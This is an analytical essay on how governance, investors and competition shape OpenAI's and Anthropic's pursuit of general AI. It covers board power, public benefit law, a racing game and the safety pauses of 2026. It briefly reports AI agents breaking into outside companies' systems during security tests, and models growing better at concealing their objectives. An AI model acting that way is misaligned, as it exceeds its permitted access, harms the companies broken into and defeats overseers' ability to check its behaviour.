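| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI? | OpenAI's nonprofit board | OpenAI declares it, and an independent panel of experts must confirm it |
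| Can Microsoft use OpenAI's models after AGI? | No | Yes, until 2032, with safety guardrails |
| Can Microsoft pursue AGI on its own? | Restricted | Yes |
| Must OpenAI offer Microsoft its computing business first? | Yes | No, but OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's computing |

OpenAI and Microsoft each got something they wanted, but the nonprofit gave up an important power. Its board could no longer keep a general AI system from Microsoft, OpenAI's largest commercial investor, by declaring that OpenAI had built one. The nonprofit gave up this power in a negotiation rather than losing it in a vote, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to restructure and Microsoft could ask for concessions in return.

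### November 2023

OpenAI's board had nearly complete formal power when it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Investors couldn't remove the directors, Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Altman was chief executive again five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff, none of whom had a vote.

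The employees' threat to follow Altman to Microsoft was credible because they could have rebuilt most of OpenAI there. Microsoft had offered to take over their shares, and it already had the computers on which OpenAI trained its models and a licence to the existing technology. It needed the employees to develop new models, since the licensed ones were going out of date. If the employees had left, the board would still have controlled OpenAI, but with few people to carry out its mission.

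The board also weakened its own position by saying publicly only that Altman had not been consistently candid with it, which gave employees little reason to accept the decision. If it had presented its evidence and had a respected successor ready, some of them would probably have stayed. So the episode doesn't prove that a nonprofit board always loses to financial interests.

The board's defeat was only partial. Altman and Greg Brockman came back without their board seats, and an outside law firm reviewed what had happened. But Altman regained his seat in March 2024, and of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on.

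Anthropic's investors and clients asked at the time whether the same thing could happen there. Brian Israel, the company's general counsel, told them it couldn't. He had a point about the legal structure, since Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss the chief executive themselves and its directors must consider shareholders' interests.

But the informal pressure that defeated OpenAI's board could also arise at Anthropic. If the trust's directors dismissed Amodei, the other founders could leave with him, as they left OpenAI together. Amazon and Google have computing power, money and AI teams, and either would probably want to hire them. Anthropic would be better able to survive such a walkout than OpenAI was, because it has several computing suppliers and raised about $117 billion from its listing, but it would still need people who could build frontier models.

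### Do mission guardians help the mission?

Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter compare both labs to the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the company in 2000, it agreed to independent directors who could overrule Unilever to protect the brand's social mission, and who chose their own successors. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would stop selling ice cream through its Israeli licensee. Seven American states together sold nearly $1 billion of Unilever investments, and Unilever's market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell Ben & Jerry's, against the directors' wishes.

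Fried sees the same pattern at OpenAI. The directors who thought Altman couldn't be trusted with safety lost their seats, Altman stayed, and researchers worried about safety left. Fried concludes that guardians with too much power can hurt both investors and the mission, because the people they overrule will find a way to bypass them.

He preferred Anthropic's structure because, at the time, a large enough majority of investors could abolish the trust. He thought this would make the trustees push for safety without going too far. Someone who worries about AI safety might reasonably see the same power as a defect, since the trust exists for times when investors want it to back off. If thezvi is right about the new charter, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust. They know much more about AI than a typical fund manager does, but they also own shares.

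The comparison with Ben & Jerry's has limits. The fall in Unilever's value probably had other causes too, and an ice cream company can't cause the kind of harm that justifies such an unusual structure. Fried counts only three companies that have tried guardians of this type. Foundations have controlled some large Danish companies for decades without a similar disaster. The foundation that controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, has about three-quarters of the votes. But it also owns more than a quarter of the shares, so it loses a lot of money if it makes a bad decision.

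Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* presents this as an advantage because it lets them weigh the public's interests against those of shareholders. Independence removes one reason to approve a dangerous release, but it doesn't give trustees the time or information to discover that a release is dangerous, so they depend largely on the executives they are supposed to oversee to identify the danger.

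### What the law requires

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, and so is OpenAI's business. Directors of such a company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people it affects, and its stated purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The word "balance" leaves directors a lot of freedom. Suppose Anthropic's board could release a model now and earn $5 billion, or spend three months testing it first. If the directors inform themselves and have no personal conflict of interest, a court will accept either decision as long as a sensible person could have made it. The law protects the board from shareholder complaints if it gives up the $5 billion, and protects it almost as well if it takes the money.

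Directors of ordinary companies also have more freedom than people often think. Meta's board could delay a model on the grounds that a disaster would hurt shareholders in the long run, and a court probably wouldn't interfere. Public benefit status matters mainly when directors want to do something good for the world but clearly bad for shareholders, even in the long run.

Members of the public can't sue to enforce the balancing duty, though anyone harmed by a model can still sue over the injury under other laws. Only shareholders with a minimum holding can enforce the duty. In a listed company, the minimum is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is smaller. At Anthropic's closing price on 30 November, $2 million would buy about 18,800 shares, so many investment funds qualify. In a private company, the minimum is 2%, which is worth $25 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation. Very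 few investors own that much, and those who do invested for a return.

State officials have more influence at OpenAI, because they supervise charities and the foundation is one. The attorneys general of Delaware and California let the restructuring go ahead only after OpenAI made commitments about safety. One is that directors of the business may consider only the mission, not investors' financial interests, when they decide questions of safety and security. This is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance the two, but enforcing it depends on officials finding out about a decision and being willing to challenge it. Fried suspects that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to relax the agreement if the company's structure made it hard to list its shares at a good price.

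A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. xAI gave up a similar status in Nevada in 2024, without announcing it, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. Anthropic couldn't do this so quietly, because its board would have to propose the change and the trust chooses most of the board.

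## Do these incentives together speed up, redirect or slow the pursuit of general AI?

Anthropic must pay about $70 billion for computing and leases by the end of September 2027, whether or not it thinks its next model is safe to release. In the long run that money has to come from customers or investors, and both are easier to persuade when a lab has one of the best models.

On balance, the motives of funders, customers and executives therefore probably speed up the pursuit of general AI. The need for revenue redirects some of the work, mostly towards programming, but programming tools help labs build better AI. Labs slowed down several times in 2026, mostly after something went wrong and only for weeks at a time.

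### How rivalry turns into a bill

No paid model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google has stayed on top for long, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Models that anyone can download are only about four months behind on average. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic had released nothing new, customers would have kept using its older models only until a rival offered something better.

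The companies also compete for money. When Anthropic filed in June to go public, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put it ahead of OpenAI and xAI but warned that its lead could be brief, because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. By late October, Meta was trying to raise up to $95 billion by selling new shares, and SpaceX had signed a $40 billion deal with Apollo to lease chips and servers, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test*. Each company can point to the others' spending when it asks investors for more money.

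Labs have to order computing years before they know how much they will need. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, however little it uses, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*. The main exception is a $120.5 billion deal with SpaceX, which either company can end with 90 days' notice.

Revenue is much less certain than these costs. Customers who paid by use supplied 83% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and they can cut back at short notice. The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) cites a calculation by Henry Blodget, an analyst during the dotcom boom, that Anthropic's revenue grew by 88% in February but by only 4% in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could leave it short of cash and increase the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1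 Confronts Doomsday*.

Suppose a lab expects $100 billion of revenue next year and will owe $70 billion for computing and $20 billion for everything else, leaving a profit of $10 billion. It then delays a model to test it, and revenue comes in 15% lower. If the lab paid for computing only as it used it, its computing bill would also fall by 15% and it would still make $5.5 billion. With a fixed bill, it loses $5 billion. Fixed commitments therefore make it more expensive to delay a model for testing, even if the lab's staff care about safety as much as before.

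Falling prices add to the pressure. Morningstar calculates that the price of the same amount of AI work, at the same quality, has fallen from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents, TechCentral.ie reports. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, thinks usage is growing so fast that even a 90% price cut wouldn't shrink total spending on AI. But a lab can still lose revenue if its own customers switch to other models. At Vercel, a platform that sends developers' requests to different models, open models handled over half of the text in August, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending.

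Labs look for more money wherever they can find it. OpenAI started selling adverts, and both OpenAI and Anthropic concentrated on programming and went back to investors. The new money pays for more computing, which gives their rivals another reason to spend.

Anthropic has more freedom than this chain suggests. It had $146.6 billion of cash and similar assets before its listing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Updates IPO Filing As Investors Push For Lower Valuation*. That was about twice the payments it had committed to make over the following year, so it could have afforded to delay a model by several months. OpenAI has less freedom because revenue from its customers covers less than half of its costs.

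### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs each choose between racing and pacing, which means taking longer to test and secure each model. The numbers below are made up and stand for everything the labs want, including profit and influence.

| | Lab B paces | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A paces | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| Lab A races | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 5, B gets 5 |

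If lab B paces, lab A gets 10 by racing and 8 by pacing. If B races, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing. Racing is better by 2 in both cases, and B faces the same choice, so both labs race and get 5 each, although each would get 8 if both paced. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can happen even if neither lab is greedy or reckless.

Now suppose racing lowers a lab's payoff by 3, because it loses customers or has to pay for damage. If B paces, A gets 7 by racing and 8 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 3 by pacing. Pacing is now better for A whatever B does, and any reduction above 2 would have been enough to make it so.

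Liability might not cost a racing lab much, because a lab can't pay more than it is worth. If racing brings a 10% chance of causing damage of 30, the average damage is 3, but a lab worth 15 would lose only 1.5 on average, so it will race. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophe could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, Nolan reports, so a court could not make the company pay for all the damage either.

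Other labs may also share the losses that one lab causes. Anthropic warns that a serious incident at any frontier lab could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Suppose each lab that races causes a loss of 3, split equally between the two labs. Racing then adds only 1.5 to A's own losses, which isn't enough to stop A from racing. Both labs race and end up with a payoff of 2 each.

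Real labs make this choice again with every model, which gives them a reason to cooperate. Suppose each lab paces until the other one races, and races from then on. A lab that breaks the truce gains 2 in that round but loses 3 in every later one. It does better to keep the truce if the chance of another round is always above 40%. If its rival notices one round late, the lab gains 2 twice before the losses start, and the chance has to be above 63%. Inspections therefore help even when inspectors can't punish anyone, because they shorten the time a lab can cheat unnoticed.

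A lab's beliefs about general AI can also break the truce. If it expects the winner of the next round to have self-improving AI that nobody can catch up with, it has little reason to care about later rounds. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals without such AI. A lab that believes this will find it hard to wait.

The game leaves out a lot. There are more than two labs, some of them in China, and a truce among American labs could collapse if a lab outside it kept going. Labs can also choose how much to pace. The payoffs exclude the effects on everyone else, including the people an accident would harm or a faster cure would save.

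Some founders also think that being at the frontier is good for safety. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported in 2023 that Anthropic's founders held this view. A lab that believes this has a reason to race besides money, so it would take a larger penalty to make it slow down.

### Four readings of the same companies

Critics of the labs argue that commercial pressure speeds up the pursuit of general AI and weakens safety. Wharton professor David Hsu says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic is asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up. Executives partly agree, and Sam Altman has said that labs can't let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way of their responsibility, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*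 (2026).

Others see revenue as a distraction from general AI. Engineers who improve OpenAI's advert auctions or make a chatbot friendlier aren't making the models more capable. This argument is strong for adverts but weak for programming, the labs' best business so far. Anthropic's models write a large share of the company's code and do more and more of its research, so improving them for customers also speeds up work on the next model. Sales also pay for research that donors could never have afforded.

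Amodei partly shares a more optimistic view, that customers and liability reward caution. In the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), investment researcher Trevor Noren says the immediate question for investors is how "model misbehavior" affects a lab's ability to grow. But customers can reward only the caution they notice. A bank will leave a lab whose agent breaks into the bank's systems, but it may never learn that the lab skipped a test for a worse failure.

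Finally, sceptics see general AI mainly as a story for raising money. The research firm New Constructs called Anthropic's listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". OpenAI also has a direct financial reason to claim it has reached general AI. Of the $50 billion that Amazon committed to OpenAI, $35 billion depends on OpenAI either listing its shares or reaching general AI, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI Stock IPO*.

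The labs' commitments are good evidence against the sceptics. The Irish Times points out that start-ups often make bold claims about the future but rarely back them with so much money. A company that only wanted to tell investors a good story would not need to sign hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of contracts that it can't cancel. Anthropic's founders also sold less than 2% of their shares in the listing, though they had another reason to hold on to them, since a big sale would have alarmed buyers. The people running the labs probably believe the story, but they could be wrong.

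### A product push and a dropped pledge

In December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" that put improving ChatGPT ahead of adverts. This delayed the adverts by only weeks, so OpenAI lost little revenue. Investors showed no sign of objecting and had put in much more money by the end of March.

OpenAI's code red shows how strongly a rival can hurry a lab, but it is weak evidence about the pursuit of general AI. A company that only wanted to keep its users would have done the same. OpenAI was improving an existing product, so the episode fits the view that revenue diverts labs from general AI at least as well as the view that revenue speeds up their pursuit of it.

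Anthropic's decision in February 2026 was more directly about safety. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards it requires as models become more capable. Anthropic removed the policy's pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

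In the game's terms, Anthropic was refusing to accept a payoff of 3 while a rival got 10. It gave up nothing by making the change, and if the change makes an accident more likely, the public will bear much of the added risk. Investors had no reason to complain, and in May they valued the company at $965 billion.

Anthropic may have dropped its pledge because it sincerely concluded that pausing alone would let less careful labs take the lead. It refused the Pentagon's terms that same month, so it wasn't simply giving in to whoever had money. But the Pentagon contract was tiny compared with what a long pause could have cost a company whose revenue nearly doubled in February. The dropped pledge is probably the best evidence that competition weakens safety rules, because Anthropic wrote the rule itself and the new wording depends on what its competitors do.

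### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it again paused training of its most capable models after further incidents. At the end of that month it held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, the Los Angeles Times reports.

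Anthropic's prospectus also discloses accidents in which four AI models got into outside systems during security tests, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These accidents first harmed the companies that the agents broke into. The labs then bore most of the cost of the pauses, which was probably modest. At Anthropic's rate of spending in the first half of 2026, leaving all its research computers idle for a month would have wasted roughly $800 million, or about 5% of its revenue for those six months, but a lab can use many of those computers for something else. A late release could cost more, especially if customers switch to a rival's model while they wait.

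Investors stayed with OpenAI and valued it 47% higher in November than in March. The valuation was lower than the company had hoped, but the fall in AI shares explains the shortfall at least as well as the pauses do.

These pauses support the view that liability and customers give companies a reason to be cautious, though mostly after an accident. A company whose agents have just broken into another business has to worry about lawsuits and angry customers, so it might pause even if it didn't care about catastrophe. Anthropic's delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft has a similar explanation, because its models are among its most valuable assets.

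OpenAI's withheld model is better evidence of caution because OpenAI gave up sales before the public had used it. But a model that fails safety tests can also be a bad product. Businesses don't want an agent that accesses other people's computers without permission, so OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withhold it.

### Everyone agrees to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay asking labs to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop. Under his proposal, labs would take enough time to secure each model, and outside evaluators with nearly the same access as employees would confirm that they had done so. Altman agreed and promised evaluators the same access at OpenAI, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", The Indian Express reports.

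An executive loses very little by calling for a joint slowdown. In the game, each lab gets 8 if both pace and 5 if both race, so even a lab that will race unless its rivals stop has a reason to ask everyone to pace. A slower race could also suit these three companies commercially, since Anthropic's growth was at its weakest of the year, OpenAI was dealing with its accidents, and Musk's lab was behind.

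The labs' next actions are better evidence. Letting in evaluators gives up some secrecy, and it addresses a weakness in any truce, because labs can't otherwise see whether their rivals are cheating. thezvi concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will go ahead with the evaluators but wants the rest of the plan to cover the whole industry. SpaceX signed its $40 billion chip deal around the same time. The deal doesn't prove that Musk was insincere, since chips can serve customers as well as train new models, but there is no public sign that any of the three companies cut its chip orders.

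Funders had little reason to object to a plan that didn't yet bind anyone. Technology investors reacted much more strongly in November, when the election results raised the prospect of restrictions that Congress could enforce.

### Why did OpenAI postpone its listing?

Altman gave safety as his reason for not taking OpenAI public in 2026. He told Fortune that even a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’ for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026).

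But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. It wrote in June that it wanted to do some things that were "likely easier as a private company". In August its finance chief, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would be public in 2027, or earlier if business went well, and that the money it had raised in March gave it flexibility. So in his interview a month later, Altman ruled out only the early listing that Friar had said was possible. Waiting also lets OpenAI see how investors treat Anthropic, as TechCentral.ie points out, and put off publishing its full accounts.

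The delay could still be expensive. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that some analysts thought being first to list could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once. OpenAI will probably also have to wait for Amazon's remaining $35 billion, although it reportedly has until the end of 2028 to list. Shareholders and staff who want to sell have fewer chances to do so.

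None of OpenAI's large funders is known to have left over the delay, and many private investors welcomed it. Safety may have influenced Altman's decision, but OpenAI would quite likely have waited until 2027 anyway. The delay did not itself slow OpenAI's research, because the company kept raising money privately.

### What did investors pay attention to?

Anthropic's prospectus devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 pages in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News. In it, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that AI could speed up its research so much that the company can't test new models properly. As models get better at concealing their objectives, the company may also get worse at measuring whether they behave as intended, Nolan reports. But thezvi argues that Anthropic plays down the danger, because the prospectus mentions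 existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most failures of control as ordinary engineering problems.

Anthropic warns investors that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with rivals that don't adopt them. It also warns that competition could pull it away from its mission and damage the culture it credits for its success, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*. These warnings give Anthropic some legal protection whether it is too cautious or not cautious enough, and they don't commit it to delaying anything.

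Investors knew about the catastrophic risks before they lowered their valuations of Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times described warnings about those risks on 30 September, when the company was still hoping for a $2 trillion valuation. In late October, some investors cut their estimates from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, after Anthropic had shown them some of its finances.

Asianet Newsable, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that investors who then pressed for a lower price were worried about volatile markets, having too much money in AI already, political opposition to data centres, and how soon companies such as Amazon and Meta would profit from AI. The reported concerns did not include catastrophe or pacing. In June, PitchBook had likewise called Anthropic's reliance on a few suppliers "the priced risk".

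Political opposition is a partial exception, because some of it comes from fear of AI. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash* reported before the filing that Anthropic would call public hostility a key risk, whereas SpaceX had said little about it in its prospectus. Investors may therefore have priced in some of the danger indirectly, by considering restrictions that frightened voters might demand.

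Share prices are a poor measure of the worst risks. Suppose a share is worth $100 if all goes well. A 5% chance that an accident leads the government to close the company reduces the share's value to $95, because the investor could have put the money somewhere safer. A 5% chance that AI kills everyone should hardly change the price, because no other investment would be any use either. Even investors who believed everything in the prospectus might therefore have paid about the same.

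Pacing should be easier to price, but a moderate delay has only a small effect on a company's value. If investors want a return of 10% a year, postponing all of Anthropic's future profits by six months lowers its value by a little under 5%, or about $70 billion on a valuation of $1.5 trillion. The loss would be larger if rivals won its customers in the meantime. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" over safety, Hindustan Times reports. The shares opened 34% above the offer price, so any reaction to his promise would have been impossible to pick out.
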